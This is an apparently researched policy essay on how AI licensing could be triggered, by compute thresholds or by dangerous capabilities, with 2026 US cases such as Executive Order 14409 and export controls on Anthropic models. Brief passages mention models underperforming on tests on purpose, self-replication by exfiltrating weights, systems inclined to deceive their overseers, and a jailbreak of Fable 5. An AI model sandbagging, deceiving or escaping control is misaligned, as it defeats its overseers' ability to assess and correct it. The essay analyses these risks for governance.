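Better data may be part of the explanation, and some methods may also help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, though the experiments stopped at 10^18. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and to a better division of compute between parameters and data.

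If that is right, the table exaggerates the problem at the bottom end. A laboratory with a small budget would get only a small part of a leading company's savings, and fixed thresholds would become less effective more slowly for small developers than for big ones. But better data can help at any scale, and Epoch AI thinks it is a better explanation for recent progress, since capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

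The price of running a finished model is separate from the compute needed to train it, though people often discuss the two together. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, which don't change how many operations it takes to train a model. Correcting for both leaves a threefold yearly gain, but in the operations needed to run models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical post revised in February 2026, compares that figure with two others and notes how closely the three agree, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 8-month figure is for training models and the 7½-month figure is for running them.

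### Thresholds that move

The natural response is to lower the threshold as methods improve. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that a May 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 would have done this through its definition of the models it covered. The definition included any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks of general performance, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

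This threshold would have fallen automatically as training became more efficient, but it would have lost most of the advantages of using compute. A developer would have had to predict its model's test scores before training and choose among benchmarks that disagree. The standard of comparison was also hypothetical, since nobody was known to have trained a model with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature replaced the clause with a count of operations and a minimum cost of $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill.

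An agency can instead revise the compute threshold periodically. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold. California's later law on frontier AI, *California SB 53* (2025), imposes transparency duties rather than a license. It sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the department can only advise the legislature. Its criteria include how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

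Revising a compute threshold periodically keeps the count simple between revisions. But with yearly revisions, the threshold would be off by a factor of 3 at the end of each year if efficiency improves threefold annually, and by a factor of 10 if Epoch AI's best guess is right. A developer planning a run that will finish after the next revision also can't be sure which threshold will apply.

A deeper disagreement is over whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability has to fall as training gets more efficient, while one meant to single out the leading models has to rise as the largest runs grow. SB 53 takes the second approach, since the department's recommendations must keep the term "frontier model" applied to models at the frontier. The AI Act leans the same way, defining high-impact capabilities as those that match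 or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler infer from this that its threshold should follow the frontier.

A threshold set relative to the leaders keeps the number of regulated companies small, but a developer may need its rivals' secret figures to apply it. Also, a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

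The argument for raising the threshold is that society may adapt over time. Defenders can use the better models too, and hospitals or banks may have repaired the weaknesses that an older model could exploit. Heim and Koessler therefore think a threshold needs to fall no faster than efficiency improves. They also see a dilemma, because a falling threshold would cover start-ups and universities, and sparing developers with small budgets was one reason to choose compute.

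### Whether falling costs make a license unenforceable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, thought in 2023 that no adjustment would make licensing work. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, on their site AI as Normal Technology, they point out that a malicious developer can train a model without applying for a license. To prevent this, the government would have to monitor data centers for large training runs. As training gets cheaper, it would have to watch smaller and smaller users of computing power, in every country that has them, until the surveillance became intolerable or failed. They expected licensing to gain "a few years" at most.

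Their evidence was that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. They also cited Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, which took 60 days to train on 384 Nvidia A100 chips at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. At the chips' maximum speed, that comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the 10^26 threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested a month later.

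Costs have since fallen faster than in the image example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold each year and training efficiency about threefold, which together make a given capability almost four times cheaper each year. The efficiency gains alone would cut the number of H100 chips needed to train a given model from 10,000 in 2022 to about 1,000 in 2024.

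Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that open models small enough for a personal computer trail the frontier by a year or less. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about containment, but only partly for the reason they gave. Someone still has to train such a model and publish its weights, often using far more hardware than the people who download it have. Regulators could require that developer to get a license before releasing the model, if it operates in a country that enforces the requirement. This would no longer work once anyone can train a dangerous model from scratch on cheap hardware.

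In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett (2026) accepts much the same mechanism but draws the opposite conclusion. He cites estimates that training efficiency improves 3- to 60-fold a year (the top figure is MIRI's own) and agrees that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He wants governments to act before then by gathering large clusters of chips into monitored data centers, lowering the compute threshold and the maximum size of unmonitored clusters as needed, and restricting research that makes training more efficient. He proposes an international ban on training above a threshold, which is stricter than a license. Controls on chips and on what researchers may study would also replace a duty that a company can check against its own budget.

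The strength of the objection depends on how people use the time. A temporary license could be worth having if it gives governments and companies a few years to test the most capable models and repair weak systems before such models become common. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes a version of this case. If nobody uses the time, the license only delays the spread of these models, and it still has the drawbacks Narayanan and Kapoor describe, including more market power for a few companies.

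### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example is DistilBERT, the student of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and only 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT.

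The student's compute count includes its own training run but normally not the run that produced the teacher. The AI Act's rule on synthetic data adds the operations the teacher uses to write training text, but these are far fewer than the operations needed to train a model good enough to write it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises but does not settle the question of whether the larger model's training should count as well.

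The gap between a student model's training compute and its capability matters less when one company trains both the student and its teacher, because training the teacher may already have brought the company under the law. It matters more when the student learns from a rival's model, because the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took, and the rival has no reason to disclose it. A related method called kickstarting allows the student to surpass its teacher, so two models could both stay below the compute threshold even though the second would have crossed it if trained from scratch.

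Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a model reuses another. At the maximum, a distilled model that took 10^25 FLOP to train would count as 10^26. Their examples range from distilled models that matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, to MiniMA, which was distilled from Llama 2-7B with a fiftieth of the compute. A single multiplier would be easy to apply but wrong for most models, and setting a separate one for each model would require the regulator to study it first.

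### Reinforcement learning and "effective compute"

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet beat it at many tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach models to reason through problems at length.

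In an example from Epoch AI, a company might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve similar performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Laws that include post-training, such as California's and the European Union's, would count the $2 million but not the $180 million of pre-training it replaced.

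This mismatch should shrink as post-training takes a larger share of total compute. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, but Epoch AI thought this pace could not last much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. The New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra suggests that Epoch AI was right and that training compute still matters for the most capable models. But Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 suggests that it matters less for models just behind, or even at, the frontier.

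Researchers measure such savings by estimating how much more pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to do as well. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied this method to OpenAI's o1 and its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. On a test of PhD-level science questions, o1's gain was equivalent to using about nine times GPT-4o's compute, although the additional training for o1 had probably increased compute by less than 20 percent.

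Multiplying a model's actual compute by its efficiency gain gives its "effective compute", and a law could set its threshold in that unit. By that measure, o1 would have roughly nine times the effective compute of GPT-4o. But the result depends on the test. In the same analysis, the efficiency gain for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was four times as large on a mathematics test as on the science test. Suppose a model was trained with 10^25 FLOP and its methods multiply its efficiency by 5 in science and 20 in mathematics. Its effective compute would be 5 × 10^25 on the science test, below a 10^26 threshold, and 2 × 10^26 on the mathematics test, above it.

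Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. Before training, a developer can only forecast it, and outsiders can't check it without seeing proprietary methods. Companies could also choose favorable tests or make a model underperform on purpose. Of all the fixes for compute thresholds, this one loses the most of the advantages that made compute attractive as a trigger. Heim and Koessler think effective compute suits companies' own safety policies, since companies have the necessary data.

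### Longer reasoning and added tools

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer immediately or reason at length first. Extended reasoning makes its output 10 to 20 times as long but doesn't change its training compute, because the model is the same in both modes. Epoch AI estimates that the model's total advantage over its predecessor was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute (the plausible range is 1 to 100 times), and that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. Since the two effects multiply, each would be equivalent to roughly a threefold increase.

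Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can typically replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They want thresholds to account for inference, but a training license can't easily do so because the developer doesn't know beforehand how long customers will let the model run. If the weights are open, the developer doesn't find out afterward either.

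Cost limits the problem to some extent. An answer that takes a thousand times as much compute is too expensive for ordinary use, though perhaps not for someone who needs only one good answer. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of reasoning might be feasible only on large clusters, which his proposal would already monitor. Reasoning also helps with some tasks more than others. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing.

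Tools change a model's abilities in a similar way. On a difficult test of technical expertise across 100 fields, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7 percent with tools, more than 3 points above its score without them, according to *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry*. Training a model to use tools adds to its training compute, but connecting it to a search engine or a company's files does not. An earlier version of SB 1047 defined post-training modifications to include giving a model access to tools or combining it with other software, according to a California Assembly analysis.

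The modified system may contain several models. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that important capabilities increasingly come from groups of agents that share information and call on one another's tools. The total training compute of the models in such a group would be a poor measure of what the group can reach or do.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk, partly because many techniques that greatly improve performance add nothing to training FLOP and so are "completely ignored by compute thresholds." The growth of reasoning models since then has strengthened her point.

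Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of a threshold, since they want compute only as a first filter. This keeps the count simple, and it is a good answer to the complaint that compute covers harmless models, because a later test can exempt them. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach that test. Efficient training, distillation and longer reasoning all cause this kind of error.

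### When several runs or firms make one model

Anyone counting training compute also has to decide which operations belong to the same model. Suppose firm A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and firm B continues training it with another 4 × 10^25. The resulting model took 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither firm used 10^26 itself.

Executive Order 14110 didn't specify how to treat such a case. The final version of SB 1047 counted fine-tuning as creating a new covered model only if the original model was already covered, so it would apparently have missed firm B. SB 53 improves on this by adding the compute from the original training run to that from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, which puts firm B's model over the threshold. However, the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use,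 enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, neither firm meets that definition, though a court might attribute the inherited compute to firm B.

In the European Union, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Firm B used 44 percent, so it becomes a provider. The law firm Freshfields says that if a firm can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead.

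The rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further development by that company, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model. A company therefore can't restart the count by dividing its work into stages or hiring a contractor. Turning GPT-4o into o1, however, probably took less than 20 percent extra compute, so an independent firm could make an equally large improvement to an open model and stay well below one-third.

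Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower limit for the United States, with later training counting once it adds up to more than 15 percent of the original compute. They derive the figure from a scaling law. They treat a 2 percent fall in loss as the smallest improvement that stands out clearly from random variation, and solve for the extra compute that produces it:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is a 14.4 percent increase, which they round up. The aim is to exempt routine adaptation. In late 2024 Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, too many for any agency to sensibly track.

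The exemption creates another sharp cutoff. If firm B adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 13 percent, the total is 1.02 × 10^26, but the addition doesn't count and the model stays below the threshold. A firm that used the same total in a single run would need permission. Loss is also a poor guide to the abilities gained in reasoning training, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge research in which fine-tuning with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute greatly improved performance. Counting every operation is simpler when one developer does all the work. With several developers, someone has to pass on reliable records, and the last firm to modify the model may become responsible for training it had no part in.

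Developers may also plan training runs to finish just under the threshold. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, warned in 2024 that the European threshold gives companies an incentive to stay below it without necessarily making their models less dangerous. A developer that shrinks a run planned slightly above the threshold loses very little performance. Under the simple scaling law, with the exponent of 0.15 that Pistillo and Villalobos use, reducing a run from 1.05 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP raises the removable loss by less than 1 percent.

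Under the AI Act, training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as the quality of its data and the number of its users. This gives developers less reason to stop just below the threshold, but a developer that correctly calculates that its model is below it can still learn later that the strictest duties apply.

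## Dangerous capabilities as the trigger

Compute thresholds cause this trouble because the number of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do. A capability trigger requires a developer to get a license based on those capabilities directly. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he preferred this approach, although he thought it was harder.

### The four parts of a capability trigger

A law with a capability trigger has to name an ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and set the level of that ability at which a license becomes necessary. It also has to specify a test, including which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. Finally, someone has to run the test or accept the developer's results, and rule on doubtful cases. If S(M) is the score of model M on the test and T is the level in the law, the developer needs a license when

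S(M) ≥ T

If the legislature leaves out part of the capability trigger, someone else will supply it. A law that mentions hacking without setting a level of hacking ability leaves an agency to set one. If the law sets a level but doesn't specify a test, each developer can pick the test on which its model scores lowest.

The formula describes a model that *has* the capability. Anderljung and colleagues preferred models that *could have* it, and the word "could" covers two different doubts. A model may not exist yet, or a finished model may be harmless until someone adapts it. Their definition includes a foundation model that someone could fine-tune into a severe danger in a single narrow field. Almost any model could conceivably be dangerous, so a law with this wording needs a minimum probability, p, as well as a level:

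P(S(M) ≥ T) ≥ p

Suppose developers plan 50 projects in a year, each with a 2 percent chance of producing a dangerous model. If the threshold p for requiring a license is 1 percent, all 50 projects need one, although on average only one will produce a dangerous model. If p is 5 percent, no project needs a license, and any project that produces a dangerous model goes ahead without one.

A law could instead cover models *built to have* the capability. The developer knows its purpose before training starts, so this wording gives early notice, and it suits the program that researchers set to search for toxic molecules. It works badly for general models, which develop dangerous skills as a by-product of useful ones. A security firm that trains a model to find flaws in its clients' software would need a license, but a company whose chatbot learned the same skill from reading a lot of code would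 not.

In 2023, Altman's examples of dangerous capabilities were persuading or manipulating people, helping to create novel biological agents, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. Each example names an ability but does not specify the other three parts.

Persuasion is the vaguest of the dangerous capabilities, since every successful advertisement persuades somebody. A legislature would have to decide whether a model must outdo an ordinary person or a professional, whether it must change behavior or only beliefs, and how long the change must last. Anderljung and colleagues describe a narrower capability, which is producing and spreading highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation with minimal instruction. That excludes an effective sales pitch, but officials would still have to define "highly persuasive."

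The danger of a model's help with biological agents depends largely on who gets it. A trained virologist can do a lot with a small hint, while a novice may fail even with complete instructions. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a model that lets a non-expert design and synthesize a new biological or chemical weapon. Altman's word "novel" would exclude help with a known disease such as smallpox. Any test has to use a harmless substitute, because volunteers can't be allowed to make a real weapon.

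The result of a self-replication test depends on what the tester gives the model at the start, even though the test looks easy to score because a copy either runs or doesn't. A model that already has access to its own weights only has to copy a file, whereas one behind working security has to get past it first. Being able to replicate also doesn't mean a model is inclined to, and Anderljung and colleagues worry most about future systems that are both able and inclined to deceive the people in charge of them.

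The following table gives one possible way to complete each example. The numbers are invented.

| Ability | What Altman left open | A complete trigger, for illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Standard of comparison, subject, duration | In an hour's conversation, changes how twice as many adults intend to vote as a trained canvasser does, and the change lasts a month |
| Help with biological agents | Who gets help, with which steps, compared with what | Doubles the share of biology graduates who complete a harmless substitute for the laboratory work, compared with a search engine |
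| Self-replication | Starting access, what counts as a copy | Gets its weights out of a secured test network and runs them on a rented server in at least 1 of 20 attempts |

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If a model succeeds in 1 of 20 independent attempts on average, it has about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.95^100). If it succeeds in 1 of 1,000, the chance is below 10 percent over 100 attempts and 63 percent over 1,000, and a determined user could probably make that many.

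### Closer to harm than compute is

A capability trigger avoids the errors that accumulate when regulators infer danger from the number of operations used in training. It would distinguish GPT-3 from gpt-oss-20b, which is far more capable but took about the same compute to train. Some Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and the trigger would also cover any of those that are dangerous.

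With a capability trigger, no one would have to lower the threshold each year as training became more efficient. If a model gains a skill through distillation, longer reasoning or an added tool, its test score goes up, provided the testers give it the same tools and reasoning time that users will have. A very large model that is good only at forecasting the weather would not need a license.

Capability is still not the same as harm, since the same skill can help defenders. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model is better at helping people find and repair software flaws than at reliably carrying out a whole attack. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Cyber Critical", a threshold in its own safety policy. Even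 with full access to the model, the company did not rely on the threshold alone. It strengthened the safeguards and released the model in phases, on the grounds that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way in which people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

A capability trigger also has to specify whether models are tested with their safeguards on. Testing without safeguards shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, while testing with them shows what a customer can do. It makes sense to use a model's capabilities without safeguards to decide who must apply for a license, and to consider the safeguards when deciding whether to grant it. Otherwise, a model's legal status could change overnight because someone found a way around its safeguards.

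### Permission to train comes before the test

A license to train a model has to be granted before the model can be tested, and in 2023 nobody had a rigorous way to predict the test results. According to Anderljung and colleagues, skills such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian had appeared quite suddenly in several language models, and progress on standard tests had been faster than forecasters expected. Users also kept finding new abilities after release. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do.

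As a precaution, they advised assuming that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to regulate. They suggested identifying that generation in advance by looking for training runs that use a very large amount of compute, so their capability trigger becomes a compute trigger at the training stage.

A regulator could reduce the problem by approving training in stages. The developer would test checkpoints during training and need approval to continue once the scores came near the threshold. Suppose the threshold on a hacking test is 60 points. One checkpoint scores 40, so training continues, and the next scores 70. The regulator can still forbid the developer to use or release the model or to train it further, but a model with the dangerous ability already exists and someone could steal it. More frequent tests would narrow the gap between checkpoints, but they wouldn't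 help with abilities that come from post-training or from tools that users add later.

By 2026 developers could forecast average performance fairly well, but specific abilities still surprised even the companies with the best data. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told US officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

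The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials were acting on the developers' own forecast of what a system could do. That seems a reasonable basis for a request or a duty to report. It would be a weak basis for refusing a license, because developers would then have good reason to keep such forecasts to themselves.

### Comparing a project with a known-safe model

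In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues considered a known-safe comparison, which would require a license only for projects expected to surpass a model that has already tested as safe. Nobody would have to predict a danger that has not yet appeared. The exemption would grow as testers cleared more capable models. A university training a model well behind the best cleared one would not need a license.

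A regulator could ask whether a planned model will be better than one already cleared, instead of whether it will be dangerous, but this is harder than it looks because "better" has no single meaning. The planned model may be worse at law and translation but much better at biology, which is the subject that matters. The regulator would need a separate comparison for each dangerous ability, and before training the developer has only a rough idea of how its model will do on any of them.

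Comparing training inputs is no safer. If testers had cleared GPT-4.5, and the law had exempted every project that used less compute, the more capable GPT-5 would very likely have needed no license. To recognize that GPT-5 would be more capable, the regulator would have had to know about OpenAI's new reinforcement learning methods and understand what they would do. If the new project had been at another company, the regulator would have had to compare the confidential methods of two rivals.

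The cleared model may also have been wrongly judged safe, or may not stay safe. If testers missed a dangerous ability, their mistake also affects every project expected to be less capable than that model. A new tool or prompting technique can also make a safe model dangerous within months. A regulator that then withdrew the clearance would have to deal with everything developers had already trained under it.

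The comparison should become more useful once testers have found some dangerous models. Anderljung and colleagues expected that regulators could then recognize training runs likely to produce the same capabilities, even behind the frontier. Only projects between a known-safe model and a known-dangerous one would require difficult judgments. But developers and officials would have to agree on which models are dangerous, and Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this in June 2026.

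### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, in April. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

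The order therefore contains a capability trigger. Who decides and roughly which ability counts are public, but the test and the level are secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The trigger is also narrow. None of Altman's three examples appears in it, although a model that can copy itself out of a secured network would presumably do well on a hacking test. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

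Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies for this designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The section ends with a rule that it may not be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

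Formally, then, a developer can ignore the whole process. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Wilson Sonsini raised the possibility of export controls, which the disclaimer does not mention. A model that the NSA singles out for its hacking abilities would be a strong candidate for them.

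### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, the publicly available Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that his letter required a license to export or re-export the models, or to transfer them within a country. The requirement also covered giving access to any foreign person anywhere, even one who worked for Anthropic.

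The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The rule concerned foreigners, but Anthropic cut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

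Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces this to a report by Amazon researchers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays a third explanation from an official, who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

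These reasons would lead to different triggers. The risk of foreign military use depends on who the users are, and the risk of a jailbreak depends on the quality of the safeguards. The third reason depends more on the state of the government's defenses than on the model, so a restriction based on it should end when the repairs are finished, even if the model has not changed.

Anthropic disputed the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also argued that no company could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so applying this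 standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

This argument is a version of the known-safe comparison, with models already on the market as the reference. It is strong if the facts were as Anthropic described them, because withdrawing one model does little when others offer the same help. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and the argument doesn't address what Fable 5 might do after a broader jailbreak, which the company expected someone to find eventually.

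The government has not released enough information to check either account. Just Security noted at the time that officials had published neither the order nor their reasons for it. On June 18, a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluation and the factual basis of its finding. According to S&P Global (2026), Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler said at a July hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to.

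On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In his letter, he mentioned that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to the company's security commitments. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

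### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Instead it released the model first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reports that the administration would approve customers case by case. It isn't clear what criteria officials used. OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

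The preview lasted less than two weeks. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The administration completed the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), but the White House would not disclose the contents. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

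Others have tried to get the framework published. More than 25 organizations on the left and right sent a letter to the White House, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September, with nearly everything of substance blacked out. Gary Marcus, who had proposed pre-release reviews at the 2023 Senate hearing, published some of the pages but could learn little beyond the names of two officials involved (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

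### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret. It may contain working attacks or unpatched flaws, and the choice of tasks could reveal which American systems the NSA considers vulnerable. Publishing the test would also spoil it, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them. VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work on encryption, which is a reason to be discreet about results as well as tests.

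An enemy would learn very little from knowing the threshold on a secret test, but a developer wouldn't learn much either, since it can't run the test. Developers need to estimate beforehand whether their models will cross the threshold. A public practice test of similar difficulty could let them do that without exposing the real one.

The procedure has the least need for secrecy, because publishing the deadlines, the rules for choosing trusted partners and the way to contest a decision would not show anyone how to attack a computer. Constantin reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not.

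The order offers developers one remedy: they can ask whether a model qualifies while they are still working on it. This gives them more notice than a test at release would. But Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no time limit for the answer and that the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". A developer that disagrees has little basis for a challenge because it can't see the standard or the record. Asking also works better for companies that already talk to the White House. Stan reports that officials previewed the finished framework for selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Those developers have the most to lose from a mistake because they can't take back a model once they have published its weights.

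The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centers take no money from AI developers, and their secure facilities would allow the test to stay classified. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would fix the weakest part of the current arrangement and add a modest delay, but developers would still not know the threshold.

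### Whether this is licensing

The order by itself does not create a license, because it gives the government no enforceable power to refuse permission. The Congressional Research Service describes the scheme as expanding voluntary oversight "while stopping short of formal licensing".

The June directive required a license for specified activities, but it applied to only two models, both from Anthropic, which complied at once. It was formally an export license requirement, but Transformer argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The article calls the result a licensing regime of the worst kind because it was arbitrary, came after release, and rested on no formal testing or agreed thresholds. These features are also the main difference from the 2023 proposals, under which a developer would have known that it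 had to apply.

GPT-5.6 is the disputed case. OpenAI agreed to a request, and no published order compelled it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress replies that the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which had released its models after officials tried to get it to wait. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because the administration now determines the standards, the early users and the release date. He concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but he objects to a president having this power without published rules or a court to check it. He adds in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it remains unclear which models the framework covers.

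Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the power rests on a statute and a transparent, fair process. The company and Conner therefore object mainly to licensing without a stated trigger.

Conner is probably right about the largest American developers, because it is hard to refuse a request from an official who can take your product off the market within two hours. It is less clear whether the system reaches anyone else, since a small company that has never seen the framework may not know there is anything to ask permission for.

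VandeHei's December 6 report points further toward licensing. It says the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". A rejection that a company obeys amounts to a refused license, whatever the framework calls it. But VandeHei does not name the models or a source for the claim, so outsiders cannot tell whether those decisions were based on the classified benchmark or, as in June, on something else.

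## How well dangerous capabilities can be measured

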